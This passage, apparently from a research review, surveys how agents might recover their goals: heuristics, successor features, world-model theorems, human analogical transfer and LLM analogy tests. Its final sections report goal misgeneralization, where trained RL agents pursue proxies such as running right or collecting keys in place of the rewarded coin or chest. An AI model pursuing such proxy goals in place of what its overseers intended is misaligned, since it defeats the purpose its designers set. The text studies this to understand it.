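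Relaxation also affects how much a heuristic can reveal about a goal. According to johnswentworth, good heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the agent's goal. For someone short of time, checking the diary first is useful whether they are planning a holiday or a trip to the dentist. In a given maze, the same few bottlenecks matter for most pairs of starting point and destination. This helps an agent that has just adopted a new goal, since much of what it knows will still be useful. But it also makes goal recovery harder, because a heuristic that would serve almost any goal is weak evidence that the agent has a particular one.

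### Storing plans as rules

Even a guided search takes time, so an agent that expects to return to the room should keep the result. It could store the six steps of its route, which would help only from the same starting cell. It could store the best step from each of the 31 cells other than the exit, which would work anywhere in the room. Or it could look for a short rule that fits all 31: go right, go up if a wall is in the way, and in the last column turn towards the exit. This rule also works in larger rooms with the same layout. In a room where the gap is at the bottom of the wall, an agent following the rule goes up to the top row and gets stuck there. If it still has its goal, it can notice that it isn't getting closer to the exit and plan again.

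Geffner describes a planner that produced such a rule automatically. The planner had to move a marker onto a green block among several stacks without knowing which block was green. The marker could detect only whether its cell was empty, held a green block or held a block of another colour, and whether it was at table level. The planner worked on one arrangement and returned a small table of instructions with two internal states. The instructions make the marker climb to the top of a stack, come down, move one place to the right and repeat this until it finds a green block. They work for any number of blocks in any arrangement, and following them requires no planning.

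Agents can also store the answers to small problems that keep recurring, such as how to get out of the building. According to johnswentworth, this speeds up a search but isn't a heuristic, because it doesn't steer the search. Lucius Bushnaq replied that ignoring constraints and remembering answers both replace a hard problem with an easier related one. For goal recovery, whether stored answers count as heuristics matters less than whether the agent records what each answer was for. An agent with that record can replace an answer that stops working, while an agent without it is in the same position as the corridor agent.

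### Reusing old value estimates

An agent can sometimes act on a new goal without planning at all, by reusing what it learned while pursuing old ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores a single number for each action, the reward that should follow, and that number is of little use once the reward changes. An agent can instead record what each action leads to, and decide separately how much those things are worth. Suppose that a list of features φ describes what happens at each step, and that a goal is a list of weights w, so that the reward for a step is φ · w. The *successor features* of an action are the features that the agent can expect to follow it under a policy π:

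ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …].

The value of the action for any goal w is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

Suppose an agent at a fork has two old habits, one learned when only apples earned reward and the other when only pears did. Going left and then following the apple habit brings a discounted total of three apples and no pears. Going right and then following the pear habit brings a discounted total of one apple and two pears. If the agent adopts a goal under which an apple is worth 1 and a pear is worth 2, left is worth 3 and right is worth 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so it goes right. It can repeat the comparison at every step, taking the action that looks best under any of its old habits. As long as its records of what each habit brings are accurate, it will do at least as well by the new goal as it would by sticking to any one habit.

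The records stay accurate only while actions keep their old effects. If someone moves the pear trees, the agent will keep expecting two pears on the right until it learns otherwise. Such an agent would pass the first of Manusky and colleagues' tests on mice, in which a drink lost its value, but fail the second, in which the lever began to delay the drink. The new goal must also be a combination of features that the agent already records, so an agent that never kept track of lamps can't use this method to find one.

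### The stumbler and the strategist

Peterson, Müyesser and colleagues (2018), in *Combining imagination and heuristics to learn strategies that generalize*, tested whether a program could turn the values it had learned in one setting into a strategy for others. They used Wythoff's game, in which two players take turns to move a piece across a grid towards the top-left corner. The piece can move any distance horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and whoever puts it in the corner wins. Every position is either *hot*, meaning that the player about to move can force a win, or *cold*, meaning that this player will lose against perfect play. A player wins by always moving to a cold position. With φ now standing for the golden ratio, about 1.618, the cold positions other than the corner are

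(⌊kφ⌋, ⌊kφ²⌋) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

and their mirror images, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first few are (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7).

The program has two layers. The lower one, the *stumbler*, plays on a small board and learns a value for each move in each position by trial and error. The upper one, the *strategist*, does not play real games. It labels a position cold if the value of its best move is near 0 and hot if that value is near 1, then trains a small neural network to predict the label from the position's coordinates. Because coordinates exist on boards of any size, the network can label positions the stumbler has never visited. The strategist tests the resulting map of hot and cold positions in simulated games on a larger board, and if the map does well, it influences which moves the stumbler explores.

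Müyesser, Dunovan and Verstynen (2018) reported on an early version in *Learning model-based strategies in simple environments with hierarchical q-networks*. One map reached 70 per cent accuracy on a 300 by 300 board, using a stumbler that had played only on a 12 by 12 board. The network had found the two lines along which the cold positions lie but not the gaps between them. A standard neural network that estimated the value of each move did little better than chance in the same training time, but it became competitive when the team described each move by the square it led to. Only the destination matters in Wythoff's game, so much of the advantage may have come from judging positions rather than moves. The team left this modified network out of the main comparison because this description of moves wouldn't work in most tasks.

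Müyesser and colleagues also tested the early version on changes to the rules. Without telling the program, they switched it from Wythoff's game to Nim, which has no diagonal moves, and then to Euclid, which also restricts how far the piece can travel. When the program detected that its results had become worse, it stored its map and started learning again. When it played the three games a second time, it did well as soon as it had detected each change. By then it had a stored map for each game, so this was closer to reusing what it had learned than to working out something new.

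Peterson and colleagues report that labelling positions as hot or cold, combined with imagined play, helped the program learn faster and transfer what it had learned to new games. The map itself can't always carry over unchanged, because it depends on the rules as well as the goal. Wythoff's game and this two-dimensional Nim have the same goal, but in Nim a position is cold when its two coordinates are equal, so a player who moved to (1, 2), a cold square in Wythoff's game, would give the opponent a winning position.

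The experiment shows that a program can turn values for particular moves into a more general aim, leaving the opponent on a cold square, and then choose moves in positions it has never seen. This is not goal recovery, because the researchers rewarded winning directly and supplied the idea that positions come in two kinds. In a conference version, *Combining heuristics with counterfactual play in reinforcement learning*, Peterson, Myesser and colleagues (2018) also built in the fact that cold positions are symmetrical about the diagonal. They write that the strategist succeeded on harder boards only because of this hint, and that the hint would apply to few other tasks.

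The more recent *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network that plays the same game without learning, because it is built around the known formula for the cold positions. An exhaustive check of a board with 64 positions confirmed that the network never loses from any of the 57 where the player to move can avoid defeat. This shows how well a network can play once it has the right rule, but a person had to find that rule.

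### What the agent has to know about its world

Planning requires a world model. To ignore a wall usefully, the agent must know where each step would take it if the wall weren't there. The strategist's map shows which squares are good, but a player still needs the rules to know which of them it can reach. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The model can also be slightly wrong if the agent watches the results of its actions. Geffner reports that the program that won the first planning competition with unreliable actions planned as if every action would work, and replanned whenever one didn't. This approach works poorly where a mistake is hard to undo.

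Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, ask whether an agent could do without a world model and still be good at many different tasks. They prove that it couldn't, under these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The dynamics don't change, and the agent can see the whole state.
- The agent has at least two actions and chooses among them without randomness.
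- It takes a goal as an input. For every goal up to a certain complexity, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a repair robot's goal might be either to carry out every step of a repair or to find an engineer. A goal's complexity, or depth n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

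The proof uses goals that make the agent's choices reveal what it expects. Suppose that one tile in a corridor is slippery, so that a step to the right moves the agent only 70 per cent of the time, and a researcher wants to find this out from the agent's choices alone. The researcher offers a goal with two alternatives, and the agent's first step shows which one it has chosen. If it first steps left, it succeeds if at most k of its next ten attempts to cross the tile work, and if it first steps right, it succeeds if more than k of them work.

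With k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is about 35 per cent, so a good agent steps right. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so it steps left. The researcher raises k from zero and sees the agent switch between six and seven, which puts the probability of crossing at close to 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a complete model of the dynamics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, a revised version of the work, give the largest possible error for a transition with true probability P as

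√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that is half as successful. An agent can therefore fail often and still contain an accurate model, provided it can handle long sequences. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

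They also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted model was still fairly accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to those that can't see the whole state, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

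The theorem applies to agents that are good at demanding tasks, such as betting on how many of ten steps will succeed. Few everyday tasks resemble these bets, and an agent could be good at ordinary errands without being good at them. Richens and colleagues think that other sets of simple tasks would probably also be enough. They add that the result shows only that the agent's policy contains the information. The agent may not use it to plan.

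The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar environment, whereas goal recovery is supposed to help an agent in an unfamiliar one. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires knowing more, in particular what causes what. Suppose that a lamp comes on whenever a door unlocks. An agent can pursue any goal in that building without knowing whether the lamp's switch releases the lock or the lock turns on the lamp, but it needs to know once someone takes the lamp away.

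### The goal that the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method infers a world model from a policy and a goal, so the goal must already be known. The agent in the theorem pursues whatever goal it receives, so the theorem can't show which goal an agent would pursue if nobody gave it one.

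An exit-seeker and a lamp-seeker could therefore have the same accurate model of every corridor. This fits the view of Ruthenis's critics that problem-solving ability can serve many goals, but it doesn't refute his view that training would tie that ability to one of them. It also means that a researcher who assumes the wrong goal can extract a distorted model. If the lamp hangs just before the slippery tile and the exit is beyond the tile, a lamp-seeker will stop in front of the tile. A researcher who thinks the agent wants the exit could conclude that it expects to slip.

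## What analogical reasoning shows about goals and transfer

An agent may not have to plan from scratch for a new problem if it has solved a similar one before. Psychologists call the old problem the *source*, the new one the *target*, and using the source to solve the target *analogical transfer*. The old solution rarely fits the new problem exactly, so an agent that knows what the solution was for should be better at adapting it. Experiments on people mostly support this, but they also show that people often don't think of a useful solution they have in memory.

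### The fortress and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, and both needed prompting.

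Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off an explosion. The general divides his army and sends the groups along different roads to converge on the fortress. The researchers suggested using this story as a hint, and all ten students who had read it and were free to consult it gave the converging answer, compared with none of the ten who read no story.

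Other students read versions of the story with the same problem but a different solution, and most carried over the solution they had read. When the general found an unmined road, seven out of ten students proposed sending the rays down an open passage such as the gullet. When he dug a tunnel, eight out of ten proposed cutting or inserting a path to the tumour, even though the problem ruled out an operation.

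A second experiment, with 143 students, came closer to testing the role of purpose. In one story the general attacks the fortress, and in the other he must stage a parade that people throughout the country can see and hear, or lose his rank. In both, he divides his troops and sends them down the same roads. The table gives the percentage of students who then found the converging answer to the tumour problem.

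| Story read first | Complete answer | Partial answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the fortress | 57 | 19 | 76 |
| Parade | 31 | 18 | 49 |
| None | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The same manoeuvre helped students much more when the general's aim resembled the doctor's. Still, about half of those who read about the parade found the answer, so a solution can transfer to a problem with a different purpose. The stories also differed in other ways. The parade story has no mines, and the troops meeting in the middle hardly matters to the parade, whereas the attack depends on it. These differences may explain some of the gap in students' success.

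Gick and Holyoak also recorded students thinking aloud. One applied the general's solution, dividing the army, to the rays without comparing the two problems. Another, who had read about the unmined road, concluded that the general had succeeded because he had new information, so the doctor would need some too. This is true of both situations but doesn't suggest anything the doctor could do. Gick and Holyoak propose that the best level of abstraction for an analogy leaves out the differences between the problems but keeps what made the solution work. A new problem provides part of the test that Ruthenis's value compilation lacks, because an abstraction that no longer suggests any action is too general.

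### Whether purpose affects the match

To use an analogy, a person has to work out which parts of two situations correspond. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed that people do this by matching the relations between objects and mostly ignoring what the objects are like. A fortress and a tumour look nothing alike, but both are surrounded by something that must survive. People also prefer *systematic* matches, in which the matched relations are themselves connected by further relations, such as cause. In her theory, the rules for matching depend only on how the person's knowledge is structured, not on its subject or the person's aims. Goals affect what the person has in mind before matching and which conclusions they find worth keeping afterwards.

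The fortress story shows how much this depends on the way a person represents a situation. In the story, mines destroy the army, while in the medical problem, the rays destroy healthy tissue. The army corresponds to the rays when it attacks the fortress, but to the healthy tissue when the mines destroy it. The mismatch disappears if the person represents both situations more abstractly, as a full force that cannot travel along a single path.

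Holyoak gave purpose a larger role, defining analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal" (Gentner, 2025, *Analogy*). In 1989 he and Paul Thagard developed this into the *multi-constraint theory*, in which similarity, structure and purpose jointly determine the match. They built a program, ACME, with a unit for each possible correspondence, such as "the fortress is the tumour". Consistent units strengthen one another, rival units weaken one another, and correspondences that matter to the goal receive extra support. Once the network settles, the program selects the strongest correspondences. A strong structural match can therefore outweigh the goal, but the goal can decide between matches that are otherwise about equally good.

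Spellman and Holyoak (1996), in *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping*, note that most theorists agree that goals influence what people infer from an analogy, but disagree about whether goals also influence the matching itself. When Spellman and Holyoak gave people situations that could be matched in more than one way, the task people had in mind affected which match they chose. This supports the multi-constraint theory, though a defender of Gentner could reply that the task changed which relations people were thinking about before they began matching.

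People can also understand a comparison when they have no problem to solve. Gentner and Clement discuss examples such as "electricity is like flowing water" and a poetic description of the moon as a pearl, and argue that structure mapping explains such cases better than Holyoak's theory does. Their examples make it hard to argue that every analogy needs a goal, but Holyoak and Thagard need only claim that a goal affects the match when there is one.

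*Purpose-Directed Analogy* (Kedar-Cabelli, 1985) argues that an analogy has to start from a purpose, because a thing takes part in many causal relations and those that matter for one purpose may be irrelevant to another. The method uses an explicit statement of the purpose to construct the relevant causal relations. Suppose the purpose is to drink something hot, the source is a china mug and the target is a polystyrene cup. The mug's handle matters because it lets a person hold the mug without getting burned. The cup has no handle, but its insulating sides do the same job, so the handle corresponds to the sides. If the purpose were to hang the mug on a hook, the handle would matter for a different reason and the polystyrene cup would be useless. *Analogy in Context* (Falkenhainer, 1990) makes a similar point with an icicle, which resembles a knife for one purpose and an ice cube for another.

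An agent with separate habits for leaving corridors, cellars and towers could compare them by structure mapping without first knowing what they were for. If its world model represents the results of its actions, it may find that each habit gets it outside, and take being outside as a candidate goal. An agent using Kedar-Cabelli's method would need to know the goal first. In the multi-constraint theory, a tentative guess at the goal could help, because it would influence the match without determining it. All three methods need a representation of what the actions cause. A heuristic lacks this, so the agent's world model would have to supply it.

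### Recording reasons with solutions

Programs of the 1980s could avoid some of this reconstruction by storing the reasons for a solution when they found it. *Derivational Analogy* (Carbonell, 1985) distinguishes two ways to reuse past work. A program can alter the old solution until it fits the new problem, or it can go back through the decisions that led to that solution and check whether the reason for each one still holds. In the second method, the program keeps the decisions whose reasons still hold and reconsiders the rest.

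Carbonell's example is a programmer who has written a sorting procedure in Pascal and now has to write it in LISP. The two languages are so different that editing the Pascal text line by line would be hopeless. But the programmer can keep the main decision, to split the list and sort each part separately, because the reasons for it have nothing to do with Pascal. The programmer does have to decide again how to store the list, since that depends on the language.

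The corridor agent could use the same method if it had stored "step right, because the exit is to the right". If the exit were on the left, that reason would be false and the agent would decide again. But it stored only "step right", without a reason it could check.

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes how a program can derive a general rule from a single example by proving why the example achieves a goal. The program needs a definition of the goal, an example, and a *domain theory* (background rules about how things work). It also needs a list of the features it can test directly, so that it can state the rule in terms of them.

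In their best-known example, as Mitchell and colleagues set it out, the program learns to recognise cups. The goal is defined by function:

cup(x) if liftable(x), stable(x) and open-vessel(x).

The example is an object that belongs to Edgar, is light, and has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that points upwards. The domain theory contains three rules:

- An object is liftable if it is light and has a handle.
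- An object is stable if it has a flat bottom.
- An object is an open vessel if it has a hollow that points upwards.

The program first proves that Edgar's object is a cup. It uses lightness and the handle to show that the object is liftable, the flat bottom to show that it is stable, and the hollow to show that it is an open vessel. Nothing in the proof depends on who owns it, so the program drops Edgar. Then it replaces the particular object with a variable, and is left with the rule

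cup(x) if x is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow.

This program needs only one cup to learn that ownership is irrelevant, because the domain theory already contains the knowledge that extra examples would provide. A program that learned only from similarities would need to see cups with several different owners.

The finished rule no longer mentions lifting or drinking. Like a heuristic, it goes from features to a verdict, and it wrongly excludes a light paper cup without a handle. A program that has kept the definition of the goal can correct this by adding to its theory that an object is liftable if it is light and narrow enough to grip, then deriving a second rule for paper cups. A program that kept only the first rule could not do this, because it would have no record that the handle was there for lifting.

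The same procedure could show whether the lamp or the exit mattered to the corridor agent's success. Suppose the agent's goal is to be outside, and its world model includes the effect of each step and the fact that going through the exit leads outside. When it proves why its last trip succeeded, the proof depends on where the exit was and doesn't use the lamp. Generalising the proof gives "step towards the exit", which also works when the exit is on the left. But explaining a success shows only which features mattered to a given goal, not which goal the agent should have. If its goal were to stand under a lamp, it could explain the same trip just as well, and would learn to step towards the lamp.

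An agent could instead take "reward arrives" as the goal and try to prove why it was rewarded. It would need background rules about what causes reward, which a newly trained agent may lack.

### Teaching people what the steps are for

Students who learn from worked examples often memorise the steps without learning what each group of steps achieves. Richard Catrambone tested a simple remedy in a series of experiments that he brought together in *The Subgoal Learning Model* (1998). One of his examples concerns 219 lawyers, of whom 180 own one briefcase, 17 own two, 13 own three and 9 own four. To find the probability that a lawyer owns exactly two, using a standard formula, students need the average number of briefcases per lawyer:

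(1 × 180 + 2 × 17 + 3 × 13 + 4 × 9) / 219 = 289 / 219 ≈ 1.32.

Some students saw only the calculation, while others also saw a label on the top line explaining that it gave the total number of briefcases. Both groups could usually solve new problems that needed the same steps. The label helped when students had to find the total in another way, such as by adding up figures. Students who had learned "multiply, then add" tried to multiply or got stuck, while those who knew they were looking for a total could find it by other means.

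This is some of the clearest evidence that knowing the purpose of a step helps people replace it. Margulieux, Guzdial and Catrambone (2012) found in *Subgoal-Labeled Instructional Material Improves Performance and Transfer in Learning to Develop Mobile Applications* that labels also helped beginners learning to program. An agent recovering goals, though, is not given labels. Catrambone thinks a label works partly by showing learners which steps belong together, which prompts them to work out why. If so, part of the benefit comes from the learner's own explanation, and an agent might get that part by grouping its actions and asking what each group achieves.

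A solver who knows how a new problem corresponds to an old one may still fail to solve it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) separate matching two problems from *adaptation*, which is changing the old procedure to fit the new problem. In one of their problems, a marching band has one person left over when it forms rows of 12, 8 or 3, and nobody left over in rows of 5. The solver can take 24, the smallest number divisible by 12, 8 and 3, add 1 to each of its multiples, and look through 25, 49, 73 and so on for a number divisible by 5. Students had already studied a solved problem about plants in a garden that used this procedure. Some failed to solve the band problem even when the researchers told them which numbers in the two problems corresponded.

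Knowing the purpose of a step helps with this kind of adaptation. Someone who knows that the 1 stands for the person left over can change it to 2 if two people are left over, but someone who remembers only "add 1" has no reason to change it.

### Failing to notice

In their first fortress experiments, Gick and Holyoak told students that the story might help. In a later experiment, they gave only some people a hint. They had 27 people memorise three stories, one about the fortress and two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory test. After a short break, everyone tried the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 people who were told that one of the stories might help gave the converging answer, compared with three of the 15 who were not. Two of those three gave only a partial answer and said that they had not considered using the stories.

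Memory doesn't explain the difference, since the hint group had recalled an average of 32 of the fortress story's 43 statements and the no-hint group had recalled 34. People given the hint had almost no trouble finding the right story and using it, even though the hint didn't name the story or explain the analogy. Those without the hint had the same knowledge and, presumably, the same ability to apply it.

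In the last experiment, 37 people memorised only the fortress story, some of them after spending ten minutes on the tumour problem. Without a hint, 43 per cent found the converging answer, including two people who had found it before reading the story. With a hint, the total rose to 76 per cent. So 12 of the 26 people who solved the problem after reading the story did so only after the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made people significantly more likely to transfer the solution.

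Working on the problem first didn't make people more likely to notice the analogy in Gick and Holyoak's experiment. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that when people left a puzzle unsolved and later came across a clue analogous to its solution, they did better on the puzzle than they usually did after a break, even though nobody had told them the clue was relevant. An unsolved problem may therefore keep people alert to things that would help, at least while they are still interested in the answer.

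In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to help people notice the analogy by drawing out the principle behind the first solution. They asked people to summarise the story, or added a statement or diagram of the principle. None of these made much difference when people had read only one story. Reading two stories with the same kind of solution and describing how they were alike helped more. Many people who compared two stories this way, such as the fortress story and one about a firefighter who puts out a burning oil well with foam from several hoses, arrived at the general idea of converging forces themselves. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that two stories led to more solutions than one, both before and after a hint, and that people who better described what the stories shared were more likely to solve the new problem.

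The statement and the diagram helped people who were given two stories, but did little for those given one. This suggests that people can be told the purpose of a solution without storing the solution in a way that brings it to mind later. After a single story, people seem to remember it as military history with a moral, so a problem about a tumour doesn't remind them of it.

Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples as the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer. They also found that people who compared two examples of a negotiation principle were better at recalling an earlier case that followed the same principle, even though they had not made any comparison when they first learned about it. An agent could therefore make old knowledge easier to find by comparing its current problem with a similar one, without reorganising everything it had stored.

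### Language models

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) makes the best-known claim that language models can reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave OpenAI's GPT-3 several kinds of text puzzle without training it on them, including number patterns, word analogies and strings of letters. GPT-3 did as well as university students or better on most of the puzzles, though the students were better at judging which stories had the same causal structure. GPT-3 also produced the converging answer to Duncker's tumour problem after reading the fortress story. This is weak evidence of transfer, because people have written about the problem for decades and the answer was probably in GPT-3's training text.

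Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied with puzzles that were unlikely to appear in such text. In an ordinary letter puzzle, if abc becomes abd, then ijk should become ijl. Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, or replaced it with symbols, and gave the new order to people and to GPT models. People did well on the simple puzzles in any alphabet, while the models did much worse in the unfamiliar ones. If the models had learned the abstract relation "next in order", changing the order shouldn't have mattered so much.

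Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) that the rearranged puzzles also test whether a model can count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and so could count reliably, solved the puzzles about as well as people did. This shows that the model could work out the right relation, but people can solve the simple puzzles without a computer.

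Further results in 2025 were mixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell extended their tests to number patterns and stories. The models did worse on one of two variations of the number patterns, and unlike people, they chose between stories partly based on the order of the answers. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues found components inside models that convert words into abstract variables according to how the words are related, others that continue the pattern among those variables, and others that turn the result back into words. This mechanism is closer to Gentner's theory than to recall of similar text, although a model can contain it and still fail to use it reliably.

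The failures in this dispute come mainly from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. The puzzles also reveal little about purpose, because changing abc to abd has none and a model can solve the puzzle from its structure alone. Each puzzle also presents the source and target together and asks for the analogy, so the model never has to notice the analogy itself. To test whether models can notice analogies, researchers could write new pairs of problems, place the solved problem from each pair among many irrelevant documents, and compare how often a model uses it with and without a hint. They could also add a note on the solution's purpose to half of the solved problems.

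### Where a purpose helps

Knowing the purpose of an old solution helps most after a person has connected that solution with the new problem. The person can then tell which correspondences matter and replace a step that no longer works, as Catrambone's students did when they found a total by a different calculation. Knowing the purpose matters less when the old steps fit the new problem unchanged. About half of the students who read about the parade solved the tumour problem, and one student solved it by copying the general's manoeuvre without comparing the problems.

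Knowing the goal does less to bring the solution to mind. Everyone who memorised the fortress story knew the general's aim, but without a hint most of them didn't think of the story when they read about the tumour. A purpose can help people find a solution if it is general enough to describe both problems and they think of both in those terms. "Capture the fortress" is too specific to describe the tumour problem. "Overcome something whose surroundings must survive" describes both, but few people remember a war story that way until they have compared it with another story.

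An artificial agent might have less trouble noticing that a stored solution applies, since it could check each one in turn. That would be slow with a large store, and the agent would still need a record or a guess of what each solution achieves. An agent that has only left corridors is like someone who has read only one story. Once it has also learned to leave cellars by the stairs, it can compare the two habits. In a tower, it is then more likely to think of what they have in common than of "step right".

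## Which goals trained reinforcement learning agents pursue in new environments

Agents trained on CoinRun behaved much like the corridor agent. In this simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in which the coin was the only source of reward and stood at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

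The agents might have learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end, so the researchers made the wall passable to find out which. Each agent had an *actor* that chose its actions and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. An agent that studied itself could therefore infer a goal that doesn't involve the coin, either standing by the wall if it examined its critic or going right if it examined its actor.

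### How much variety it takes

Ruthenis predicts that more varied training will bring an agent's goal closer to the rewarded outcome. In CoinRun, agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at a random spot in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

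The wrong goal was harder to train away in mazes. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right-hand corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so finding keys was the main difficulty. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys is the kind of proxy goal that Ruthenis expects an agent to find in its heuristics.

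The amount of variety may matter less than how training treats rare situations. Suppose the coin is out of place in 1 per cent of levels, and an agent misses it in all of those but succeeds in the rest. The agent still earns 99 per cent of the available reward, so training that maximises average reward puts little pressure on it to fix the error. Ruthenis expects an agent's goal not to match the reward fully, for much the same reason.

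*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest *regret* in any level. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score. An agent that misses the coin in a level has the maximum regret there, however rare such levels are. In grid-world tests, existing methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust than training on random levels, though they did not always find a policy that minimised the largest regret.

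All these remedies change the training. An agent that recovered its own goals might be able to correct itself afterwards, but *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that did not. It learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following an expert that knew the order. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. If it had worked out that it followed the expert in order to visit the spheres correctly, it would have had a reason to stop. But it may never have had cause to doubt the expert during training, so this shows only that an agent doesn't automatically question a habit that has started to fail.

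### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

These experiments show that agents can learn the wrong goal, but offer little help in predicting which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this by training agents to find objects in small mazes and then making them choose between objects.

Each maze was a grid of eight by eight squares with randomly placed walls. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it, and an attempt ended after 200 steps. The goal was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of these 12 objects, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black object. They used the 12 original agents and 96 retrained copies to study how preferences depend on training. For their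 later analysis, they added agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that earned nothing, for a total of 298 agents.

Brown and Young placed two objects in every test maze. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had learned to pursue, and tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs. They ran 100 attempts per pair and recorded which object, if either, the agent reached first.

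The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in their training determined how they should choose between two unfamiliar objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, in the same way that chess players have ratings. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance. Scores like these can't describe an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all the agents, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, not counting near-ties.

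Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects, and diamonds influenced it only weakly. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

An earlier experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite, a preference for colour over shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Brown and Young attribute their own result to a known tendency of convolutional neural networks, which they used, to classify images by shape. The two results suggest that the preferred feature also depends on the particular shapes and colours, so agents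 in other environments may not prefer shape to colour.

Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some of their preferences from the first. One that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second goal's new feature less than they would have without the first stage of training. For instance, after training on a red cross, an agent that had first learned to pursue a red object of another shape valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In some cases, performance didn't dip when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature that the agent already pursued.

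### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's *latent policy gradient* model predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It describes an object by a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes, and an agent by a list w of ten numbers, the *latent variables*. The value of the object to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers, the same for every agent, which determines how strongly each feature drives learning and how training on one feature affects the value of another. When objects a and b are in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

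exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 allows for an attempt in which it reaches neither.

The model simulates training by adjusting w in small steps. Each step makes the agent more likely to reach the current goal object, with a bonus of weight τ for behaviour that stays somewhat random. If there is no distractor, the adjustment is proportional to

(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ,

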